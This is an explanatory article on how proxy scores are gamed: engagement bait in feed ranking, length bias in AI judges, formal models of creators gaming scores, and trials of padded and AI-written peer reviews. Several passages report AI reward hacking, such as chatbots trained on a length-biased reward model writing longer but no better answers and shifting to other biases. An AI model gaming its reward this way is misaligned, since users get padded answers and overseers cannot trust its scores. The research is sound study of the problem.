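# Length, repetition and engagement bait: how content is shaped to game rankings, recommendations and peer review

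## What proxy scores are and what counts as gaming them

A proxy score is a number that stands in for a quality that is hard to measure. Search engineers want the most useful page at the top of the results, but they can't measure usefulness directly, so they rank pages by things a computer can count or estimate. Social media companies have the same problem with posts, as do people who rank chatbots and organisers of scientific conferences who must choose among thousands of papers. Writers learn what raises the score, and some supply that instead of the quality it stands for. Common results are text that is longer than its content needs, repeated points, and posts that beg or goad people into replying.

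The target is what the designer of a score wants more of, such as useful answers or sound science. The proxy is the measurable signal that the designer scores instead. The scorer is the ranking formula, person, or model that assigns the score.

A search engine's target is a page that answers the searcher's question. The proxy is a blend of signals, such as the words on the page, which other sites link to it and what earlier searchers clicked. A formula does most of the scoring, but people do some of it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) notes that Google pays raters to label content against written quality guidelines. The paper is the write-up of a workshop for academics and people from seven large platforms.

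A social feed's goal is harder to define. The company may want advertising revenue, satisfied users who come back, and perhaps some civic good. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that platforms can't rank posts by these goals because nobody has a good way to trace such long-run outcomes back to the choice of one post for one user at one moment. Platforms instead use engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent, because they get that feedback on every post they show. But engagement is a proxy even for the company's commercial interests. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, and the terms against clickbait and ad farms turned out to matter most. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts,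 but Cunningham and colleagues report that after two years they were less active overall.

A chatbot leaderboard ranks models by how often voters prefer their answers. This win rate is a proxy for the target, which is useful answers. The voters may be members of the public, as on the site Chatbot Arena, or AI judges, which are language models that rate or compare pieces of text. AI judges are cheap, and *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) cites earlier work in which the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80 percent of the time. But a high match rate could partly reflect a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers even when they are no more useful.

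Reward models are similar to AI judges. Developers train a reward model on preference data, meaning records of which of two answers somebody preferred, and then use its score to train another model. A bias that puts existing chatbots in the wrong order on a leaderboard will, in a reward model, shape what the next chatbot writes.

In peer review, papers get scores, and sometimes the reviews do too. Authors submit a paper, reviewers (other researchers in the field) write reports on it and usually score it, and a meta-reviewer reads the reports and recommends acceptance or rejection. The target is sound science and the proxy is the reviewers' ratings. Conferences sometimes also ask authors or meta-reviewers to rate the reviews. There the target is a helpful review and the proxy is its rating, which may depend partly on the review's length. Experimenters have padded reviews to test this. Some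 reviews are now written by AI reviewers, which are language models that review and score papers.

### How a feed adds up its score

Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement. For each post that might appear, machine-learned models estimate the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The formula multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

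score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

Twitter published its version in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* describes as a first for a major platform. Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" score had the same core, with an adjustment for how close the user was to the poster. Cunningham and colleagues say the full formula often has hundreds of additional terms or adjustments, and platforms also spread out the results so that one prolific poster does not fill the screen.

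Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. An informative post has an 8 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.08 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.18. A post with a plea for comments has a 4 percent chance of a like and a 4 percent chance of a comment, so it scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 0.44 and ranks above the informative post.

The weights largely determine which post ranks higher. If likes and comments counted equally, the informative post would win by 0.09 to 0.08. The begging post moves ahead once a comment is worth more than one and a third likes. At a comment weight of 10, it could lose most of its commenters and still tie, with a comment rate of 1.4 percent.

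The ratio in this example is realistic. Social Media Today relays a reading of X's source code by the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson, who put a reply at around 5 points and a copied link at around 20, or 40 times a like. By those figures, a reply is worth about ten likes. X has also had the problem that the example predicts. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who confirmed that the algorithm once favoured replies. He said the reply predictor contributed most to users seeing ragebait, posts meant to make people angry, but added that the algorithm no longer works that way. This is an insider's account rather than an experiment, but it is consistent with a score in which an angry reply adds as much as a grateful one.

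### Engagement bait, length and repetition

Gaming a score means changing content so that the proxy rises while the target does not. One way to do this is to beg for comments, which is a form of engagement bait, or content that solicits or provokes engagement in order to rank higher. Engagement bait includes requests to tag a friend as well as calculated insults, and platforms that police it divide it into narrower categories.

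Padding is text or running time that adds no information. It raises a score when the scorer has a length bias, a tendency to rate longer content higher even when the extra length adds no value. A reviewer who spends three paragraphs restating the paper's abstract is padding, and so is a video-maker who holds back the answer until the ninth minute. Other scores favor shorter content. TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal, and the Knight First Amendment Institute suggests this may be why clips under 15 seconds continue to dominate there. *Penalizing Length* (2025) finds that automatic metrics of translation quality give longer translations lower scores, which means that cutting text is the way to game them.

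Repeating words or points within one text is a kind of padding, but it can also raise the text's search ranking if the formula counts how often a term appears. Repetition across many posts can be copying. Cunningham and colleagues recount that in 2019 Facebook looked at the most popular American pages and groups built around an identity, such as African American or Christian. People outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of them, and their main tactic was to repost copied material with high engagement rates.

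A scorer can have a bias that nobody exploits. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures an AI judge's length bias as its accuracy when the right answer is the longer of the two, minus its accuracy when the right answer is the shorter. That gap can be large even if the people or models that wrote the answers knew nothing about the judge. The bias still does harm, because honest short work loses to honest long work. Gaming starts when something changes the content to suit the scorer, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, training a chatbot on the scores of a reward model with a length bias tends to lengthen the chatbot's answers. Removing the length bias from the reward may not stop the gaming, because the optimisation can shift to another bias, which is called bias substitution here.

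Gaming can also happen when the scorer makes no mistakes. The feed formula in the example may have predicted every like and comment correctly, and its designers got the comments they asked for.

Telling gaming from real improvement is harder, because both raise the score. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, distinguish the two by their effect on the user. In their formal model of competing creators, investing in quality and using gaming tricks both take effort and raise engagement, but quality leaves the user better off and tricks leave the user worse off. Twitter's retweet count, for instance, combined retweets with a comment attached, which a creator can get easily by being offensive, with plain retweets, which better content can earn. Watch time rises when a video has more worth watching, and also when it exploits a viewer's urge to watch just one more.

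A single post can contain many changes that help readers and many that only raise its score, so it is often hard to say whether the whole post counts as gaming. Judging each change separately works better. A worked example that a confused reader needed makes an answer longer and more useful, but a paragraph that restates the question only makes it longer.

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart described the general principle now called Goodhart's law, which is that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control what others do. For example, longer answers may well have been better on average before anyone rewarded length, but the reward gives people a reason to make answers longer without making them better.

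### Why a correlation with length settles little

Longer content very often gets higher scores, but this is weak evidence of length bias because longer content is often better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines AI judges that rank and score medical answers. It compares answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the order. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in one set of questions, and the gain reached 3 places in a set of longer conversations. These controls mean the pattern cannot come from long answers clustering on easy questions or from one wordy model that happens to be good. Longer answers could still rank higher because they contain more of what a doctor would want to know.

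Lin's experiment shows how a correlation between length and score can be mistaken for a length bias. Six configurations of two commercial language models answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then graded all the answers, usually against a scoring guide that included the official answer. Within a question, the typical rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74 for every judge. But one model wrote about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520, and their average scores were nearly the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. At the highest effort setting, the model with shorter answers scored 0.055 higher than the other.

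Lin's explanation is that, within a question, an answer that covers more of the marking criteria is both longer and better, whereas a wordier style does not raise the score by itself. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Lin's explanation seems the better one for judges who hold an answer key. The two models differ in more than length, so the judges might have rewarded length while marking the wordy answers down for missing content, but the two effects would have to cancel out rather exactly. The whole spread of scores, from 0.790 to 0.934, also appeared among the short answers, where length hardly varied. The result does not carry over to leaderboard voters, because they have no answer key.

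Human judgments have the same problem. In the original data of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the answer designed to be better was also longer in 99.3 percent of the pairs. People chose that answer 66.9 percent of the time, but these figures can't show whether they were responding to quality or length. The researchers then had a model regenerate answers to word counts meant to make the better answer the shorter one, and asked returning annotators to judge the pairs again. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that its breakdown still does not separate length bias from substance, since a longer answer may contain more useful analysis, and writing to a word count may change quality in other ways.

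In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham states flatly that engagement on social feeds is negatively related to quality, and many of the workshop's participants had found the same on their own platforms. But Cunningham and colleagues warn against inferring that relationship from the posts users actually see. If a feed ranks by both engagement and quality, a post that scores low on one must score high on the other to appear. The two will therefore look negatively related among the posts shown, even if they are unrelated in the full pool.

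To isolate the effect of length, a study therefore has to change the length while holding the content fixed. Mathematics is convenient for this because a solution can be short or long and still be correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gives reward models sets of three responses to each question, one concise and correct, one incorrect, and one verbose and correct. A reward model may take some account of length, but wordiness alone should never lift a wrong answer above a right one. *Penalizing Length* uses a similar approach for translation, defining bias at a given length as the average predicted score minus the true quality. It compares translations constructed to have equal true quality, so any drift in the score as length grows is error.

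Most essays, reviews and chatbot answers have no fixed standard of correctness, so researchers fall back on length correction, a statistical adjustment that estimates what a score would be if length were equal. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) adds a term for relative length to the model that turns pairwise votes into ratings, which lowers the score of the paper's own training method from 20.40 to 17.30 on a set of hard prompts. Some of the lost points were presumably unearned, but others may have been fair credit for saying more, and the adjustment doesn't separate the two. Bu and colleagues, cited in *One Bias After Another*, observed that techniques for removing length bias often overcorrect.

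## Theory of when gaming a score pays better than improving content

A creator who wants a higher score can improve the content or game the score. A worker faces a similar choice when the employer can measure only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer can't see the effort, only noisy measures of some of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measured unit. The worker puts effort into each task until the bonus for a little more would only just make up for the extra work.

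Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. One teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further in 1989 and gave pupils the answers.

### When quality and gaming compete for the same effort

Suppose a score equals a × q + b × g, where q is the quality of a piece of content, g is the amount of gaming, and a and b are the points earned per unit of each. Whether rewarding gaming reduces quality depends on the effort and money needed to produce the two.

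Quality and gaming may have separate costs, as at a magazine where reporters write the articles and a different desk writes the clickbait headlines. If quality costs q²/2 and gaming costs g²/2, the magazine does best by setting q = a and g = b. With a = 1 and b = 3, it supplies one unit of quality and three of gaming. Raising b to 5 increases the clickbait but doesn't change the quality of the articles.

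Now suppose one creator has ten hours to divide between gaming and quality, and an hour produces one unit of either. Ten hours of gaming earn 30 points and ten hours of quality earn 10, so the creator spends all ten on gaming. The switch between the two is abrupt. If a unit of quality earns 1 point, the creator spends no time on quality when a unit of gaming earns 1.01 points, and all ten hours on it when a unit of gaming earns 0.99. If a unit of one takes longer to produce than a unit of the other, the creator compares points per hour.

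Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that when tasks compete for the same effort, an employer should sometimes pay no bonus at all. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not his attention to detail. The best contract of this type is then a fixed fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that the contractor will do a fair amount of work without a bonus, and that the job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no effort. A platform in the same position would do better to stop ranking by engagement, but the first assumption fits a hobbyist better than a company that depends on advertising revenue.

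The all-or-nothing switch also depends on every hour of effort being as productive as the last. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI systems and let each extra unit of effort achieve less than the one before, so effort shifts gradually. They prove that aspects of quality left out of the reward get too little effort. They also propose an index to predict which scored aspects will get too much, namely those whose weight in the reward exceeds their true worth.

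That rule fails when the reward overvalues another aspect by more, because total effort is fixed. Suppose three aspects each have a true weight of 1 but reward weights of 1.1, 10 and 0. If the system weighs the reward and true value equally, and output grows with the square root of effort, the first aspect gets about 3.5 percent of the effort, though it deserves a third. Length is also an awkward case for the index, because the model assumes that the designer places a positive value on every aspect, and padding has none.

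Gaming can be the fastest way to raise each signal separately and still be a poor strategy overall. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) give the example of a student for whom an hour of cheating adds 3 points to a test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to a homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Cheating earns more than studying if only the test counts (3 points to 2), but studying earns more if both count equally (4 to 3). If studying added only 1 point to each, no weighting would make it the best choice.

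They prove that, in general, a score can reward an activity unless people can replace an hour of it with less than an hour of other activities and do at least as well on every signal. If any rule that never penalises better signals can reward the activity, a simple weighted sum can too. This is encouraging for feeds, which already use weighted sums. A weighted sum works against a trick that raises only replies, provided that good content raises several signals at once. But there may be no weighting that works against a trick that raises replies, shares and viewing time together with little effort. The scorer also has to know how much an hour of each activity adds to each signal, which a platform could only estimate.

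### A model of creators competing for a feed

So far there has been one creator and a fixed score. On a feed, creators compete with one another and users can leave. The model by Immorlica and colleagues, which the introduction used to separate gaming from quality, includes both. In its simplest version, each creator makes one item and three formulas describe it:

- cost to the creator = q + γ × g
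- engagement = q + g
- benefit to the user = q − g/t + α

Here γ is the effort needed for one unit of gaming. It is at least 0 and less than 1, so raising engagement always takes less effort through gaming than through quality. The number t is the user's tolerance for gaming, and α is the value the user gets from content made with no effort.

The creators choose their items at the same time, and then a user arrives. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement among those whose benefit to this user is at least zero. The creator of that item earns 1, and every creator pays the cost of production. A rival who could predict an item exactly could beat it with slightly higher engagement, so the creators vary their choices at random in equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone.

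A creator in this game uses as much gaming as the user will tolerate. With t = 1 and α = 0.5, the first half unit of gaming needs no quality. After that, each further unit drives the user away unless the creator also adds a unit of quality. Items with more gaming therefore also have higher quality, even though both use up the creator's resources. The theorem requires that gaming uses some resources and that all users are equally tolerant of it. With several kinds of user, the pattern holds among items aimed at the same kind, but may not hold across the whole feed.

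The result also assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It is a large one for clickbait, because misleading headlines work when readers can't see what is behind them. For users who can't judge an item beforehand, they interpret a negative benefit as the user quitting the platform. The platform then has to know which items would make a user quit, and withhold them. Without that filter, a creator would have much less reason to offset clickbait with quality.

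They checked the correlation on survey data about Twitter, in which 1,730 people rated the top tweets in their own feeds. They used readers' ratings of how angry the author seemed as a measure of gaming, and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The rank correlation was 0.131 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed it was 0.004, indistinguishable from zero. This is weak support, both because the correlations are small and because likes are a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the same correlation would appear even if angry tweets were no better than calm ones.

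### Does it help to make gaming harder?

The paper proves that the average quality of what users consume falls as gaming gets more expensive. Creators compete until the strongest content costs as much to make as winning is worth. They still need gaming to win, so when it costs more, they have less left to spend on quality.

Solving the model for two creators, with t = 1 and α = 0.5, gives these averages for the item that the user sees:

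| Ranking rule | Cost of gaming (γ) | Quality | Gaming | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.06 | under 0.001 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Engagement | above 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Quality | any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Random | any | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Quality falls from 0.67 to 0.28 as the cost of gaming rises from 0 to 0.5, but users end up very slightly better off. When gaming is free, it cancels out everything they would have gained from the extra quality, so their benefit is zero.

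The fourth row falls outside the theorem, which assumes that gaming takes less effort than improving quality. Once gaming takes more effort, creators drop it, quality returns to 0.67 and the benefit to users rises to 1.17. A platform may therefore reduce quality by making gaming a little harder, but creators stop gaming if it becomes hard enough.

This weakens the paper's practical advice to make gaming easier, for instance by publishing the ranking formula so that creators don't have to work it out. In the example, that would raise average quality without benefiting users. Results from other models of transparency are mixed. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) finds that people using a search platform can gain or lose from transparency, depending on the parameters. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies conditions under which a firm gains by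 publishing its algorithm even though weaker candidates then game it.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) observes that disclosure leads to gaming only where people can easily change something that affects the outcome. A scorer can usually publish everything else safely, and some people will respond to disclosure by making real improvements. Secrecy also has drawbacks, as Kleinberg and Raghavan note, because the rules tend to become known through the decisions themselves and insiders gain an advantage over everyone else.

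Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, hold quality fixed and so reach a different result about the harm from gaming. Two producers compete for one user and can only push up signals such as clicks. In equilibrium both push equally hard, so the ranking is the same as if neither had tried. Making a signal harder to game therefore saves the producers wasted effort but doesn't affect the user. For users, the best weights favour signals that separate good items from bad ones and that the platform can predict accurately.

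The cancellation depends on both producers facing the same costs. If one were better at clickbait, it would presumably climb the ranking. The model also measures the user's welfare only by whether the better item comes first, so a clickbait title does no harm in itself. These assumptions explain much of the disagreement with Immorlica and colleagues, in whose model creators choose their quality and users dislike being gamed.

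### When simpler ranking rules do better

In the table, users get more from random recommendations than from engagement ranking whenever gaming takes less effort than improving content. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for any number of creators, as long as users are equally tolerant and effortless content has some value to them (α above zero). Under random recommendations, creators have no reason to make any kind of effort, so the user gets α. Under engagement ranking, creators' gaming removes nearly all of the user's benefit. If effortless content has no value, users get nothing under either rule. With two kinds of user, either rule can be better for users.

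The random rule in the model is also harder to game than a real one would be. It chooses only among items that the user wouldn't reject, and each creator can enter only one item. On a real platform that chose at random, a creator could post a thousand items to improve the odds.

Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. The proof assumes two creators, gaming that takes no effort, and many groups of users with widely spaced tolerances for gaming. Content gamed heavily enough to win over one group repels the less tolerant groups, so each creator aims at a single group. With N groups, a creator competes for only about 1/N of the audience and puts correspondingly less effort into quality. Under quality ranking, creators compete for all users at once. In one such case, average quality is at most 1/N under engagement ranking and 2/3 under quality ranking. If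 all users are alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking.

No platform can rank purely by quality, but the paper suggests that ranking by a noisy estimate of quality, based on occasional user feedback, might still be worthwhile. Facebook's trial of removing quality terms for a random group of users can't test the theorem, because creators kept writing for the whole audience. A test would also have to change the ranking rule for creators.

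### Winners can be long or lucky without any gaming

To see how a bias that nobody exploits still distorts results, suppose a judge scores a large pool of answers that average 300 words, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 100 words. The score is the sum of three parts:

score = quality + 0.5 points per extra 100 words + luck

Quality and luck each have a standard deviation of 1 point. All three parts are independent and follow bell curves. The writers know nothing about the judge, so none of them has padded their writing.

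| Answers selected | Quality above average | Luck above average | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 300 words |
| Top half by score | 0.53 | 0.53 | 327 words |
| Top 1 percent by score | 1.78 | 1.78 | 389 words |

About 83 percent of the answers in the top 1 percent are longer than average, even though length is unrelated to quality. This distortion grows as the selection gets stricter. Luck contributes as much to the top answers' scores as quality does. Their quality averages 1.78, whereas a judge who could see quality perfectly would have picked answers averaging 2.67.

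Most of that loss comes from luck. Removing the bonus for length would raise the winners' average quality only from 1.78 to 1.88. So a list of winners can look badly skewed towards long answers even when the skew has lowered quality only slightly.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the target. They regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this is the easiest version of Goodhart's law to beat, because one can discount high scores using Bayes' rule. In the example above, this means expecting 0.44 points of quality for every point by which a score exceeds the average. The discount corrects the estimate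 of how good the winners are, but it doesn't change who wins, since it applies equally to everyone.

Selection can also fail because the relationship between score and quality may not hold at extreme scores, a problem Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. Longer answers might be better on average between 100 and 600 words, but that is little evidence about the quality of a 5,000-word answer, and picking only the top scorers from a huge pool could select many answers of that length.

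El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the proxy further is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how common very large errors are. With the bell curves in the example, stricter selection keeps finding better answers, though more slowly than the scores suggest. If a few answers had enormous errors in their favour, they would get most of the highest scores, and the strong form would become more likely.

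The other two variants involve somebody changing the content or the score. In causal Goodhart, the person using the proxy acts on it directly and breaks its link with the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical case in which nobody intends to deceive. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting on its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

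In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the proxy for their own goals. The best-known example is a story about colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Engagement bait is another example, as is the behavior of workers and creators in the economic models.

In principle, data on the whole pool can separate pure selection from deliberate padding. Selection makes the winners longer than the rest but leaves the average answer at 300 words. If writers learn that longer answers score higher, the average rises. So a researcher needs both winning and losing entries from before and after writers learned about the score. Even then, a rising average doesn't prove intent, because writers may copy whatever won last time without knowing why.

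Theory can't establish how large any of these effects is, so they have to be measured in experiments on actual scorers. The half point per 100 words in the selection example was arbitrary. At a tenth of a point, the top 1 percent would average 319 words, and at a full point, 454. In the model of competing creators, raising the cost of gaming from just under 1 to just over 1 can reverse the conclusion.

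## Experiments on how human evaluators respond to padded peer reviews

The clearest test of how people respond to padding took place at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) picked ten papers and one review of each. They wrote a longer version of every review by hand, taking care not to improve it, and asked researchers to rate either the original or the longer version.

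### The padded-review trial

The team padded the reviews by opening text boxes with a sentence that repeated the box's heading, and by repeating the review's summary under strengths and weaknesses. They also wrote out answers the reviewer had already given to multiple-choice questions, and copied in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

The 458 evaluators had all worked as reviewers or meta-reviewers at the conference, but not on the paper they were given, so none had seen the original review. Each received a paper and one review of it, randomly chosen to be either the original or the padded version. They were not told that the study was about length. They rated the review's overall quality on a 7-point scale and their agreement with four statements about it on a 5-point scale.

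The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73, a difference of 0.56 points. (The paper's abstract gives it as nearly 0.5.)

| Rating | Chance that the padded version scores higher | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (7-point scale) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Coverage (5-point scale) | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness (5-point scale) | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Substantiation (5-point scale) | 0.59 | 0.31 |
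| Understanding (5-point scale) | 0.57 | 0.25 |

The middle column holds the effect size from a Mann-Whitney test. The team paired everyone who rated the padded version of a review with everyone who rated the original. A pair counts as 1 if the padded version got the higher rating, 0.5 if the ratings tied, and 0 otherwise. The effect size is the average over all pairs, which is 0.5 if padding makes no difference. The overall effect size is 0.64, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.69. This doesn't mean that 64 percent of people preferred the padded version, because nobody saw both versions.

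The 0.56-point gain from padding is substantial because most reviews are close in quality. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a model to ratings of other reviews at the conference to separate each review's quality from the harshness of the person rating it. In that model, the standard deviation of review quality is about 0.76 points, so the padding was worth roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. An average review that gained this much would look better than about 77 percent of the others.

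Coverage scores rose most, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. The coverage statement was that the review "covers all the required aspects", so on a generous reading, some evaluators may have been checking whether every box on the form had something in it. That wouldn't explain why the padded reviews also scored higher on understanding, since anyone can copy an abstract without understanding the paper.

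Meta-reviewers, who are usually more senior, seemed slightly less influenced by padding. It raised their ratings by 0.39 points, compared with 0.58 for ordinary reviewers, and the chance of the padded version scoring higher was 0.61, compared with 0.65. But there were only 124 meta-reviewers, and the confidence interval for their 0.61 runs from 0.52 to 0.71, so the trial doesn't show whether experience gives any protection.

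The trial has other limits. The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in a study and that nothing depended on their ratings. They might read more carefully if a prize were at stake. People who had reviewed the same paper might also spot repetition sooner. The confidence interval accounts for chance in who rated each review, but not in which ten reviews the team chose. Every review started short and was expanded to nearly three times its length, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of adding a paragraph to a review that is already long.

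### Correlations between the length and quality of reviews

Earlier studies had found that longer reviews get better ratings, but not whether those reviews were more helpful or only seemed so. Goldberg and colleagues cite one from the 2012 computer-vision conference CVPR, where authors rated the reviews of their own papers and length had a weak positive correlation with rated helpfulness.

Citations avoid part of this problem, because researchers who cite a paper usually haven't seen its reviews and so can't be impressed by their length. *On the peer review reports* (Maddi and Miotti, 2023) used data on 58,093 publications from Publons, a website where researchers record their reviewing. Papers with longer reports received more citations in eight of its nine statistical models, after controls for the journal's impact factor, discipline, year, funding, open access and international collaboration.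 Maddi and Miotti conclude that thorough reports improve papers.

The data don't establish that conclusion, because an ambitious paper could attract both a longer report and more citations even if the report changed nothing. Maddi and Miotti warn that reviewers may record mainly the reports they are proud of. They also found no such link among reports shorter than 200 words, which made up more than a third of the total, and left those reports out of the main analysis.

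The two kinds of study are compatible. Length may well be a rough sign of effort when nobody is trying to exploit it, and evaluators may have learned to treat it as one. The NeurIPS trial shows that they still give credit for length when it comes from padding rather than effort.

### Reviewer awards and trials of new policies

Conferences and funders already act on ratings of reviews. NeurIPS names "Top Reviewers", and Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of 30 research funders in which more than 60 percent rated every review as standard practice. Some funders discard poorly rated reviews, or keep notes on the reviewer for next time. Researchers have also proposed letting good reviewers earn credit towards the review of their own papers. Under any such scheme, spending two minutes pasting in the abstract is a much easier way for a reviewer to gain half a point than spending an hour checking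 a proof.

Experiments on peer review also use ratings of reviews as an outcome. If a new form or training course makes reviews longer, their ratings may rise even if the reviews are no more useful. Hiding which reviews came from the new form or course doesn't solve this, since evaluators can still see how long each review is. Researchers could pad some of the control group's reviews to learn how much of the gain length alone could produce.

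A large experiment at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, had this problem. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) compared a ban on language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy.

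Reviews written under the policy that allowed AI help were about 7 percent longer than those written under the ban, at 3,633 characters against 3,383. Acceptance rates were nearly the same, at 26.5 percent where AI help was allowed and 27.0 percent under the ban, as were average paper scores, at 3.32 and 3.31 out of 6. But meta-reviewers rated the reviews slightly higher where AI help was allowed, by 0.08 on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

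Kim and colleagues knew of the padding trial and checked whether length could explain the higher ratings. An extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 higher, and adjusting for length reduced the difference in ratings from 0.08 to 0.04. They call this analysis exploratory, and some of the extra text may have merited a higher rating.

The conference also randomised reviewers, which allowed a comparison between reviews of the same paper. Across 940 papers, reviewers allowed AI help wrote 199 more characters on average, about 5.5 percent. Their ratings were no higher (difference −0.007, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.10). The interval includes the earlier 0.08, so the two results are compatible. It is doubtful that AI help improved the reviews, though it is well established that it made them longer.

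Many reviewers ignored the rules, so the experiment tested policies more than AI use. In a later survey, 22.5 percent of those under the ban admitted using a language model. A detector of AI text classed only 52 percent of reviews of papers under the ban as written by a human, compared with 37 percent under the permissive policy. The reviews also grew by only 250 characters, or about 40 words, whereas the NeurIPS team added nearly 500 words. The near-zero effect on decisions is reassuring about light editing help, but it doesn't show what would happen if every review tripled in length.

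### Are AI-written reviews better or only longer?

Reviews written entirely by AI can be several times as long as human ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three language models review 50 papers submitted to the conference ICLR. Human reviews averaged 454 words, while those by OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 3,447. Llama 4 Scout produced the shortest AI reviews, which still averaged 1,893 words. The gap was smaller for papers in the journal *Nature Communications*, where GPT-5's reviews averaged 1,306 words and human reviews averaged 550.

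Much of the extra length came from additional points rather than padding in the NeurIPS sense. A typical GPT-5 review raised 36 separate points, compared with 11 in a typical human review. The GPT-5 reviews of ICLR papers identified 52 percent of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had collectively found, while a single human review identified 27 percent of those that the other human reviewers had found. When Fichtl and colleagues cut each review to the number of weaknesses that one human would typically raise for that paper, GPT-5's lead nearly disappeared. Its individual criticisms were about as likely as a human's to match another reviewer's concern, but it made many more of them.

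Whether more points make a better review depends on how much time the reader has. An author revising a paper may welcome 36 points, but a meta-reviewer with dozens of reviews to read may not. An overall quality rating doesn't separate the value of the extra points from the effect of length itself, so a favourable comparison needs some check on length.

The largest comparison by conference participants comes from AAAI-26, where all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors (by 0.67), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and thoroughness (0.48). They did worse on the other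 three, as respondents thought them more likely to focus too much on minor issues, contain technical errors and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

These figures are differences between simple averages, not adjusted for length. The thoroughness result is the most likely to reflect length, because it resembles the coverage rating that padding raised at NeurIPS. The lead on technical errors is harder to attribute to length. Respondents also disliked the length, and "excessive verbosity" was among the five most common complaints in their written comments. This is evidence against the idea that everyone simply liked longer reviews, although a person can dislike a review's length and still rate it as thorough.

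Authors' dislike of negative reviews may also have biased the AAAI survey. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending acceptance of their paper 1.4 points higher than reviews recommending rejection, even after matching the reviews for length and others' ratings. The AI reviews at AAAI made no recommendation, so authors had less reason to resent them. Authors also supplied 65 percent of the ratings of human reviews but only 29 percent of the ratings of AI reviews. The AI reviews' advantage was larger among authors than among committee members, which fits this explanation. But authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough, so disappointment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

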